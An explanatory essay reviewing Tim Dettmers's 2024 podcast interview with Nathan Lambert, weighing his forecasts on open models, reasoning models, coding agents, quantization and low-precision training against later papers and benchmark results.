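# Tim Dettmers's Interconnects interview with Nathan Lambert on open-source AI

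## The interview, its speakers and how Dettmers chooses research problems

Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist who works on making large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cheap enough for people to run on their own machines. In the autumn of 2024, Nathan Lambert, then a colleague at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, interviewed him for a podcast. Dettmers made forecasts about freely downloadable models, models trained to reason, AI agents, and how much more chips and compression could improve. A year later, he used several of these forecasts as premises in his essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (December 2025), where he argues that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do everything humans can, will not arrive.

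### The recording and the two speakers

*Interviewing Tim Dettmers on open-source AI* is the tenth interview from Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast on AI models that Lambert founded and runs. It lasts about 75 minutes. Apple Podcasts dates the episode 7 November 2024, but the recording is a little older. In it, Lambert mentions that his birthday falls on Wednesday and that he is still working on a post about why openness matters. That post, Interconnects' *(Voiceover) Why I build open language models* (2024), came out on Wednesday 30 October, so he and Dettmers probably recorded the interview in the last few days before then. They recorded it in an improvised studio at Ai2's office.

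Software produced the transcript, and Interconnects edited it only lightly. SWE-bench, a test in which an AI system must fix real bugs reported in public code repositories, appears as "SweetBent", "Speedbench" and "3Bench". These errors are harmless, but the transcript also sometimes puts one man's words under the other's name, which is a bigger problem. For example, a remark that the speaker is "not going to push you at all on this" appears under Dettmers's name after his verdict on the limits of compression, but the speaker is plainly Lambert. The remark also matters when weighing the interview as evidence, because the two ate lunch together and agreed on a great deal, and Lambert let several large claims pass with little challenge.

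Dettmers came to research from factory automation. He spent about three years there, mostly in food factories, many of them milk plants, connecting machines' data systems so that operators and managers could see what was happening. According to his web page, he took a degree in applied mathematics at the Open University while working as a software engineer in that industry. At the time of the interview, he had recently finished a PhD at the University of Washington, was new at Ai2, and was due to start as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in autumn 2025. Cohere Labs' *Frontier Local AI* (2026), which announced a talk he gave that September, lists him at both Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon.

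Lambert joined Ai2 in October 2023, as he recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He worked on post-training, the stage that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions. In the autumn he interviewed Dettmers, he was finishing Tülu 3, a large open post-training project. He left Ai2 in 2026 and now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of advanced AI.

### Quantization, open models and QLoRA

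Dettmers made his name with quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights, and training consists of adjusting them. How much memory the list takes depends on how many parameters there are and how many bits the computer spends on each:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

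A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of language models for finance, lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at close to these sizes, with 16.06 GB at 16 bits and 4.02 GB at 4 bits.

Storing weights in four bits means rounding them, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. For example, to store the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.12, a simple scheme divides each by 0.1, rounds to the nearest whole number between −7 and 7, and stores 7, −3 and 1 along with the scale of 0.1. Multiplying back gives 0.70, −0.30 and 0.10. The errors are tiny, but there are billions of them, and only experiments can show whether they spoil the model's answers. Dettmers spent much of his doctorate on such experiments.

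Few organisations can afford pre-training, the first and most expensive phase, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Some that can, such as Meta and several Chinese companies, have published the finished weights for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open models, though both speakers say "open source", a term that strictly also requires open training data and code. Anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data, such as a company's own documents.

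Ordinary fine-tuning still needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to store each weight and the data used to update it. *QLoRA* (2023), which Dettmers wrote with Artidoro Pagnoni, Ari Holtzman and Luke Zettlemoyer, presents a method that needs less. It freezes the pre-trained model's weights at 4 bits and adds small sets of new weights, called low-rank adapters. Training sends the error signal back through the frozen model but updates only the adapters, which change how the model behaves.

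For the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the *FinLoRA* table, the adapters have 4.72 million parameters, about 0.06% of the total. Fine-tuning takes 8.3 GB with the 4-bit model and 30.9 GB with the 16-bit one. In the original paper, Dettmers and his co-authors fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs) with 48 GB of memory. At 16 bits, a model that size fills 130 GB before any training starts. They matched the results of 16-bit fine-tuning, needed 24 hours for their best models, and used the method to train more than a thousand models. Dettmers tells Lambert that many companies now pull some data from their stores, fine-tune quickly, deploy the result and compare it with what they had.

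### Progress as a product of multipliers

When Lambert asks what researchers with modest computing power should work on, Dettmers answers with a picture of how AI systems improve. A good system, he says, comes from many small factors, or multipliers. His examples are a better architecture (the design of the network), better attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another), better scaling and quantization. Lambert compares this with what big companies call FLOP efficiency, the amount of result they get per unit of computation. Dettmers writes down no formula, but the idea amounts to

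quality = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

When factors are multiplied together, the product grows by the same ratio as the factor being improved. Raising one factor from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising another from 1.9 to 2 adds about 5% and may take just as much work. Dettmers says that every factor has diminishing returns and that at some point further improvement no longer makes a difference. A researcher should therefore look for a factor that is still low. Instead, he sees people get a lot of GPUs and then pick problems that require a lot of GPUs.

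This seems a sensible rule for choosing work, but it is shakier as a theory of progress because the factors are not independent. Dettmers says later in the Interconnects interview that a model trained on more text per parameter is harder to quantize, so raising one multiplier can lower another. The list of factors is also open-ended. Near the end of the interview, he concludes gloomily that quantization is nearly used up, other factors are already high, and "we quickly run out of multipliers". That general conclusion requires that nobody will find a new factor with plenty of room for improvement, and Dettmers gives no argument for that.

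### Research with few GPUs

Dettmers advises against pre-training language models but recommends working on them, because very good research is possible with very little computing power. He suggests starting with an informative baseline, a standard experiment against which to compare new ideas, that runs in four GPU-hours. Small experiments mostly don't predict the exact result at full size, but in his experience the two correlate, so he considers an idea that fails the small test definitely wrong and one that succeeds possibly right.

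The "definitely" is too strong, because some ideas could work only in large models and a small test would reject them. Still, the method is clearly attractive as a filter because it uses little compute. A hundred experiments of four GPU-hours each take 400 GPU-hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. Dettmers runs a hundred, then another hundred. Lambert adds, as a rule of thumb, that an hour is ideal for an experiment and a day or two is still good, but after more than a week it becomes hard to connect one result with the next.

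Dettmers advises researchers to first build tools for running and understanding hundreds of experiments, even if this takes two weeks. He wrote a scheduler for this purpose during his PhD. It spreads the runs over many combinations of settings, so that each value of a setting such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) occurs in a dozen or more runs whose other settings differ. Grouping the runs by learning rate then shows how much that setting matters and how much is noise. Statisticians have long designed experiments in a similar way, but Dettmers thinks the standard tools in machine learning make it hopeless to analyse a thousand runs.

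Dettmers admits that he did not always follow this. He says his software engineering got worse during his PhD because throwaway code is often the fastest way to rule out a bad idea. When Lambert asks why so few researchers put infrastructure first, Dettmers has no firm answer.

Dettmers draws on his own career to support the claim that scarcity helps. He worked part-time at Meta for about two years and could run jobs on about 500 GPUs. He chose problems that needed them and made little progress. Back at the University of Washington, with much less compute, he had to think harder about which problems to take on, and he made much more progress.

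Other details in the interview complicate this account. Even with "much less" compute, Dettmers still had a good deal at the university. It had around 600 GPUs, bought by individual professors, and any student could use the idle ones. Dettmers could usually get 100 or 200. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of papers on large general-purpose models, found that accepted papers used a median of four. He also worked on different topics in the two places. He says he spent his two years at Meta on new architectures, and that every project failed because nothing beat the transformer, the standard design. His best-known work from the University of Washington is on quantization, where there was still a lot to gain at the time. Perhaps he did better because he had moved to a lower multiplier. He would probably reply that Meta's GPUs had tempted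 him into architectures in the first place, and his career alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Dettmers also tells the story differently in *The best model for your team?*, a 2026 podcast, where he says that he did make progress at Meta, but less than he wanted. In 2024 he said he had learned from scarcity to choose better problems, whereas in the later version he learned to choose each experiment carefully and dig deep into the data. This seems slightly at odds with the advice to run hundreds of experiments. The two are consistent if those hundreds are small and the care goes into a few large runs, but he does not say this explicitly.

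By September 2026, Dettmers had turned the anecdote into a general thesis. In *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), he predicts that the most exciting work of the next decade will come from university labs because of their limited resources. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide data relevant to this prediction in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences and extracted the GPUs reported in each. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding hardware to the statistical model did almost nothing to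 help explain which papers became influential.

So researchers can do influential work without a large cluster, and that part of Dettmers's view looks sound. The data don't support his stronger claim, because more hardware went with slightly more citations. Only 38.5% of the papers named both the type and the number of their GPUs, and Chen and colleagues could count the largest machine a paper mentioned but not the hours it ran. They also compared different papers by different people, whereas Dettmers's claim is about what happens to the same researcher after losing access to GPUs.

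### Leaving quantization

Dettmers had already acted on his own rule before the interview with Lambert. In August 2024 he dropped quantization and began to work on coding agents, systems that plan and carry out programming tasks in several steps. Dettmers (2026) writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that he switched because efficiency research was hitting diminishing returns and because he had become convinced that chatbots would not bring the productivity gains people needed.

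The move was hard on him. New colleagues at Ai2 had looked forward to his help with efficient training and were surprised that he would not be giving it. He went about a year without publishing, and PhD applicants lost interest in working with him. He writes that he felt irrelevant. The work led to an open coding agent called SERA in January 2026, but in the autumn of 2024 he had little to show.

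When Dettmers tells Lambert that quantization is "kind of solved" and that it is time to move on, he is defending his decision to stop working on it, which he had made two or three months earlier and was already suffering for. He knew the subject about as well as anyone and may have been right, but he was not a disinterested judge. He later returned to quantization, and in September 2026 he reported that his lab at Carnegie Mellon was running a 35-billion-parameter model at 1.5 bits per weight.

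## What Dettmers predicted for open models, reasoning models and agents

Lambert began the Interconnects interview by asking which open models would be most useful in future. Meta had released a full set of Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Lambert assumed in his question that more would follow. Dettmers doubted it and told him, "I think we are at the end of open source models now." He had heard that Meta would probably not release an open Llama 4.

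When Lambert pressed him, Dettmers softened this, saying Meta might still give away small models. But he did not expect open models much more capable than the existing ones, and he ruled out one at "GPT-5 level". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so the name then meant the next big step in capability.

### Why Dettmers still expected open models to win

Dettmers also predicted that open source would win over time. He thought existing models were good enough and "we just need to work with them better". He expected the value to come from combining models into larger systems and fine-tuning them for particular jobs. For example, a firm that answers customers' letters might use one model to sort the letters, another fine-tuned on its past replies to draft answers, and a check that sends doubtful drafts to a person.

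Dettmers thought closed models fit badly into such systems. Customers use them through an API, which sends text to the provider's computers and returns an answer. Customers who want to fine-tune a model this way have to upload their data, can't see what the provider does with the data, and can't tell whether the system has changed since last month. He thought providers would never fix this, because they don't know what each business needs and finding out wouldn't be profitable. People who work with open models can build many different solutions and share what they learn.

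Lambert objected that companies build on closed APIs because they are cheap and easy, and that most don't need the small gains from a model of their own. Dettmers conceded that open software could not yet compete on cost, but thought it would once somebody built the infrastructure. He also expected laptops to become powerful enough to run the AI people want in everyday life.

### Llama 4, GPT-5 and the gap

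Meta released Llama 4 with downloadable weights in April 2025, about five months after the interview, so Dettmers's most specific forecast was wrong. He was closer to right about Meta's direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through an API. Meta's decision mattered less by then because Chinese companies had kept publishing strong models. Dettmers had called the Chinese models "super competitive" in his first answer, so it is odd that he treated the future of open models as dependent on Meta's plans.

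The forecast about GPT-5 failed too, though it took longer. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and its table allows a dated comparison:

| Model | Release | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November version) | 20 November 2024 | closed | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | open | 133.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | open | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
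| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | open | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | closed | 158.2 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached GPT-5's level eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out. Its 1.6-point lead is well within the scores' uncertainty, so it can't be called better on these scores. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, came out two days before GPT-5 and scored nine points lower. If "GPT-5 level" just meant a big step beyond the models of 2024, open models reached it sooner.

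Open models have remained behind the best closed models, however. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. Both figures may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

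Most recently, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. All these measurements range from three to seven months, probably more because they use different tests than because they really disagree.

### Capable is not the same as widely used

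Dettmers said that open source would win, which is a claim about use as well as capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the two diverged for a while. They say DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove the surge in Anthropic's revenue. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. That suggests heavy use, although token counts don't measure the value of the work.

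In his December 2025 essay, Dettmers admitted that open models had not had the expected impact, and he blamed the cost of running them. A large model is cheap per answer only when it runs across many GPUs and has enough users to keep them all busy, and a single company rarely has that many users. He thinks better software can solve this, and he gave Lambert much the same answer a year earlier.

The evidence on price is mixed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model scores three points below the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the software company Village, identifies the strongest model at each level of cost per task. An open model was strongest at 3% of those levels in October 2026, down from 41% in June. A buyer who can choose a smaller closed model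 may therefore have little reason to pick an open one on price.

Neither comparison includes the benefits Dettmers had in mind, being able to change the model and keep data in-house. Open models have become more useful than he expected, but they have not won out over closed models.

### Reasoning and working memory

Dettmers was even more dismissive of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Dettmers told Lambert that he was "not a believer" and called reasoning "a really bad research direction".

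His argument comes from psychology and neuroscience. Working memory is the small temporary store people use to hold and manipulate information, for example when they do sums in their heads. Dettmers treats reasoning as the use of this store, and claims that it correlates only very weakly with intelligence. He gives himself as an example, since he is dyslexic and puts himself in the bottom 5% for working memory for symbols. His other example is Lambert, who prepares little for his interviews and lets them flow. Dettmers takes this to be intuition, with no reasoning required. He grants that o1 carries out the process psychologists describe, and does so perfectly, but he thinks the process isn't very important and that people wrongly expect human intelligence to follow from it.

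The premise about intelligence is doubtful. Psychologists generally find a substantial correlation between working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and one researcher who does well despite a poor memory for symbols doesn't change that. The analogy is weaker still, because a reasoning model writes its steps down and can reread them, which makes it more like a person working on paper than one doing sums in their head. Paper helps most when someone can't keep much in mind, so Dettmers's own case could just as well have led him to expect a lot from o1.

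Dettmers told Lambert that a brain has to fetch information from long-term memory before it can reason about it, so a reasoning system needs a good way to find things. This is consistent with his later work on coding agents, where he came to see searching the code as one of the most important problems, because a model has to find a bug before it can fix it.

Lambert was more interested in o1 but hardly more confident that it would be useful. He called it the most interesting technical development of the year, but he didn't use it at all and had no idea what it was for. Later, he described an experiment from Tülu 3. His team gave a model problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions, and used reinforcement learning to make correct answers more likely by rewarding them. He wondered what would happen if this worked "for every type of example". He also said the method can make a model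 more reliable at something it sometimes gets right, but can't teach it something it never gets right.

Dettmers replied that this direction made a lot of sense. He doesn't seem to have connected it with reasoning models, but DeepSeek later trained R1 this way. In January 2025, less than three months after the episode came out, Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

The gains since then have been large. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which answers directly, and the reasoning model o3 two days apart. They scored 137.6 and 147.3 on Epoch AI's index, a bigger difference than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. The two models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. By 2026, according to Mozilla's report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had about even odds of completing tasks that take a person twelve hours.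 In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

Some of the evidence most awkward for Dettmers comes from his own team. In *SERA*, a paper with Dettmers as senior author, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4,200 recorded attempts by a larger model to solve programming tasks. The model solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. When they trained it on the recordings with the written reasoning removed and only the actions left, the score fell to 23%. They ran the second version only once, but repeated runs in their experiments typically vary by one or two points, so chance is very unlikely to explain an 18-point drop.

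### Pipelines instead of agents

Dettmers told Lambert that when he mentions his work on open-source agents, people first ask him what an agent is. His working definition was a multi-step system that makes its own plan and carries it out. He said he was not working on agents in that sense, "because I think that's not what the future will look like".

Dettmers preferred pipelines, in which people design the steps and the model carries them out, to agents. In a pipeline for fixing bugs, a programmer might have the model find the relevant file, propose a change and run a test, then propose another change if the test fails. An agent would get only the bug report and decide all of this itself. Dettmers thought that letting a model's answers determine the next step led to "a mess". He also believed that doing well on SWE-bench depended above all on getting the workflow right, and that complicated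 workflows favoured open models because people could take them apart and adjust them.

He had an equally low opinion of models as programmers, finding them "pretty useless for code", and mostly used Claude to write, think and get critical feedback. They could produce routine code or extend an existing system, but when he tried them on something harder, the result looked sensible but the details made no sense. He spent longer untangling it than he would have spent writing the code himself. He worried most about poor design choices, which slow down anyone who has to change the code later. Lambert, who called himself a weaker engineer than many of his colleagues, found the models a net benefit even though one had doubled the batch size in his code without his noticing.

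### From repairs to SERA

Dettmers's work that autumn helps explain why he emphasized workflow so strongly. He had started with an open 8-billion-parameter model that solved basically 0% of SWE-bench, when closed models solved around 30%. He read records of its attempts and found that it was bad at copying. To open a function in a codebase, a model has to give the function's exact name. This model repeatedly got names slightly wrong, after which its attempts became muddled and stopped.

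Dettmers added a search that matched each wrong name to the closest real one, and the score rose to 7%. The model also sometimes left out the marker that ends a command, so he made sure the marker was always there, and the score reached 14%. Similar fixes raised it to 24% without any change to the model, close to the 25% that GPT-4o scored with the tools of the time. Someone seeing these results could easily conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model.

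Dettmers stopped work in February 2025 because of health problems, and by the time he fully returned, the Chinese company Alibaba had released Qwen 3. He writes that it reasoned better and gave mostly correct commands, and that the bottleneck had moved from the surrounding system to training data. His project advanced when better models arrived, which also undercuts what he told Lambert about existing open models being good enough.

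He and Ethan Shen, an intern who became the lead author of *SERA*, first trained a model in two stages, to search for the faulty code and then to edit it. Just 500 examples made small models almost as good as frontier models at searching, but editing needed far more data. Training on the whole task at once worked nearly as well and was much simpler, so they chose that method.

The usual way to make training data was to insert a bug into working code, have a strong model fix it, and run the software's tests to confirm the fix. Shen and Dettmers lacked the people and computers for all that testing. The method they arrived at, with three colleagues, does without it:

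1. Pick a random function in a codebase that works.
2. Tell a strong "teacher" model that there is a bug of a certain type, chosen from a list of 51, connected to that function. There usually isn't one, so the teacher imagines a problem and makes some other sensible change, such as tidying the code or handling a rare case.
3. Have the teacher describe its change as if it were a request from another programmer.
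4. Give the teacher only this description and the original code, and let it try again.
5. Compare the two sets of changes line by line.

The comparison in the last step is a simple fraction:

r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) ÷ (lines in the first change)

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. The researchers might keep every attempt with r of at least 0.5 and fine-tune a smaller model on those records. Dettmers reports that generating 7,000 such records takes 19 GPU-days, or 19 days on one GPU.

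Even this check turned out to be unnecessary. Shen and colleagues trained models on data with different values of r, including attempts with no overlap, and found no statistically significant difference. Their explanation is that a wrong fix still teaches a model how to read a request, find its way around the code and make an edit. But the test was small and the result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.066), so the kinds of data may not be exactly equal. They also expect correctness to matter more once a model has learned these basic skills.

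The largest SERA model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified when it could take in about 32,000 tokens at once, and 54.2% with twice as many. An 8-billion-parameter version solved 31.7%. Devstral Small 2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 50.0% at the shorter length and 59.1% at the longer one. SERA was the best of the models whose data and code are also open, and the team estimates that its method matches the performance of an earlier reinforcement-learning system at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

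Dettmers cares most about what this means for private code. In April 2026 he argued that the biggest advantage of open models is that a company can train them on its own data, a stronger version of his 2024 case for fine-tuning. To test this, his team trained separate models on three public software projects. The specialised models scored slightly above their teacher on Django (52.2% against 51.2%) and Sympy (51.1% against 48.9%), but below it on Sphinx (37.1% against 43.5%). In the paper, the team rates its evidence that the student matches the teacher as low-confidence. The teacher was also a mid-sized open model, so a model that beats it could still be far weaker than frontier models.

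SERA doesn't fit his forecast about pipelines very well either, because it is an agent by the definition he gave Lambert. It gets a bug report and a few tools for viewing files, editing them and running commands, then chooses its own actions until it submits a fix.

### Using agents, and failing to automate email

By January 2026, Dettmers had spent eight months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for his own work. In his post *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he said that agents should write more than 90% of code and text. An AI model wrote more than 95% of that post and of his essay on AGI from the month before. He talked into a microphone for about an hour, had an agent turn the transcript into a draft in his style, and then edited for two hours, whereas a post like this used to take him days.

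This is a striking change from "pretty useless for code", but he was now judging somewhat different work. As a professor he wrote little code, and most of his examples are texts or small tools for himself and his students. His 2024 complaint was about the core of large systems, where a bad design causes trouble for years.

Dettmers also still doubted that agents could be fully autonomous. He argued that useful work keeps requiring design decisions, and that an agent that runs to the end without feedback usually produces work that isn't good enough. He preferred to have agents work independently in short bursts, with a person steering in between.

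Email was his clearest failure. Over two months, he spent more than 100 hours building a system to sort his messages, summarise them and draft replies. Then he timed himself. He could sort a message by hand in about five seconds. With the agent, he still had to read the summary, open the draft, check that it said what he meant and spend perhaps another minute correcting it. Rebuilding the system around keyboard shortcuts he knew well made him faster, but ordinary Gmail was still quicker. Writing replies had never taken much of the time he spent on email, so automating it saved almost none.

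Three months later, in an April 2026 podcast, Dettmers gave different advice. He said the most productive approach is to let an agent run on its own for as long as possible and spend less time instructing it. He measured his progress in tokens, and said the number he generated was doubling about every ten days. At that rate it would grow about 500-fold in three months, so the doubling can't have lasted long. Token count is also a poor measure of productivity, because an agent can summarise and draft at length without saving its owner any time, as his email system shows.

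## Whether quantization and GPUs were near their limits

As the Interconnects interview was ending, Dettmers offered to say something about GPUs and quantization. People often ask him which GPU to buy, and he answered that hardware was "close to the end" and that the next generation of GPUs would "more or less" be the last. Nvidia's main AI chips at the time were from its Hopper generation, and the next was Blackwell.

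Lambert asked whether Dettmers meant peak speed or computation per watt, and Dettmers said mostly computation per watt. He also expected little improvement in density (how much computing hardware fits in a given space) and thought networking and the efficiency of whole data centres would matter more. He stated most of this flatly, but said the view was "not fully validated yet".

His main reason was that most of the recent gains had come from lower precision, and few such gains remained. GPUs had gained special circuits for multiplying matrices, and training had moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. He thought 8-bit training hadn't quite worked out yet, but that Blackwell would make it easy because the hardware would automatically do what programmers had to work out in software. He expected most training to settle at 8 bits. He called 6 bits borderline and 4-bit training "quite questionable",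 though he thought 4 bits was fine for inference (running a finished model).

### The ceiling, and why training might stop short of it

Going from 32 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory by at most a factor of 8, and going from 4 bits to 1 would save only another factor of 4. This arithmetic explains Dettmers's remark that the field had nearly maxed out this multiplier.

He didn't expect training to get close to one bit, because the precision a model needs depends on how much text it was trained on per parameter. When a large model is trained on little text, many slightly different sets of weights predict about equally well, and rounding swaps one good set for another. With more training, the same weights hold more information until there is "basically no slack" and their exact values matter. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens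 per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 2,000. So the small, heavily trained models that people most want to run at home are the hardest to compress.

In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) tested models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters and found that 4 bits per parameter was almost always the best choice for a given total number of bits. A larger model at 4 bits therefore usually beat a smaller one at 8 bits that took up the same memory. But those models were trained on much less text than Llama 3, so they could probably lose more precision before their performance suffered.

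### Scaling laws for precision

The best evidence for the mechanism is *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues), which appeared in November 2024, the same month as the podcast. The team trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They then checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

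They first measured the damage from rounding a model's weights after training. They measured it as an increase in loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token. Their formula for the increase is

δ = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/g)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding. C, a, b and g are constants that the team fitted to its results. Since a and b came out about equal, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter, as Dettmers had told Lambert. Each bit removed also multiplies the damage by the same factor. At some point, more training text adds more rounding damage than it removes in ordinary error. A developer who plans to quantize the model would then have been better off stopping earlier.

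Training at low precision is a separate problem, because the computer rounds the numbers throughout the run and the model can adapt. Kumar and colleagues treat lower precision as a loss of usable parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/h))³

The constant h is also fitted, and the term is cubed because rounding affects the weights, the intermediate results and the stored data for attention. The paper assumes that training compute is proportional to N × D × P. With the same compute, using fewer bits therefore allows a bigger model or more training text, but makes each parameter less effective. The best trade-off in the paper's fits was 7 to 8 bits. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times larger to make up for the loss.

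That is very close to Dettmers's forecast that training would settle at 8 bits. But he also told Lambert that precision would have to rise as models became more compute-intensive, whereas Kumar and colleagues find that the best precision generally doesn't depend on the computing budget if the developer can also choose the model's size. It rises only when the size is fixed, and then slowly, with the logarithm of the budget. So Dettmers's claim applies to a company that trains the same small model for longer and longer, but not in general.

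Dettmers named no papers in the interview, saying only that a couple suggested this and more were coming. *Scaling Laws for Precision* thanks him for comments in its acknowledgements. The Decoder quotes him calling it "the most important paper in a long time". He took it as clear evidence that the field had reached the limits of quantization.

That was a lot to conclude from such small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model from 2026, has about a thousand times as many parameters as the study's largest model and was trained on more than a thousand times as much text. Kumar and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and warned that design changes can close much of the gap between low and full precision. They called their trends suggestive rather than prescriptive.

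### Training in four bits

Eight-bit training arrived even sooner than Dettmers expected. DeepSeek-V3, which came out seven weeks after the podcast, used it on Hopper-generation chips. Four-bit training is harder because a 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

To fit real weights onto that list, the computer again divides a group of weights by a shared scale, this time so that the largest becomes 6. If the largest is 0.60, the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.20 after rounding. If the group also contains an outlier of 6.0, the scale is 1, and 0.23 rounds to zero.

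NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, limits this damage by giving every block of 16 values its own 8-bit scale and adding one scale for the whole matrix. The block scales raise storage to about 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, so it takes about 4.25 bits per value but fits the values less closely. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that in one comparison, a model needed 36% more training tokens with MXFP4 than with NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

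Nvidia ran the first long test, reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4-bit NVFP4 and once in 8-bit FP8. At over 800 tokens per parameter, this should have been a hard case by Dettmers's reasoning. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on code (56.7% against 59.5%), a gap the researchers suspect is noise.

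"4-bit training" slightly overstates what they did. Most of the multiplication happens in the linear layers, and they kept 16% of those in BF16, a 16-bit format. Attention and the master copy of the weights also stayed at higher precision. When they put every linear layer in 4 bits, training broke down.

They also needed several tricks to control rounding errors. One rounds the numbers that carry the error signal up or down at random, with the closer value being more likely. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2.3. Another mixes the values in a group before rounding, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours.

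Nvidia then used NVFP4 to pretrain full-sized models that anyone can download. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion. To measure how 4-bit training affected the larger model, the researchers took copies at three points in training, switched them to 16 bits and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies. This test takes far less compute than a complete 16-bit run, but it may understate how much NVFP4 raises the loss, since every 16-bit copy started from weights that 4-bit training had produced.

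The high-precision layers still seem to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several earlier methods, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when they quantized all its layers. When they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, training with the same method reached a trillion tokens without diverging, and the final loss was less than 1.2% above the 16-bit loss. In their fully quantized runs on another model, the gap with the 16-bit loss kept growing during training, which is roughly what Dettmers's mechanism predicts.

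They also found that weaker methods often looked best early on, and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Dettmers's advice to filter ideas with small experiments would therefore work badly here, except to catch methods that fail outright.

Nvidia sells the chips that run NVFP4, so it gains if customers believe 4-bit training works, and its staff also took part in the study by Agrusa and colleagues. Some supporting evidence comes from AMD, a competitor. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model with MXFP4 rounding and needed only 5% more steps than in BF16 to reach a target loss. But their longest reported comparison covers about 2 billion tokens, or 0.1 per parameter, which leaves the model with a lot of spare capacity. They also only simulated the 4-bit arithmetic, so the experiment can't show any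 gain in speed.

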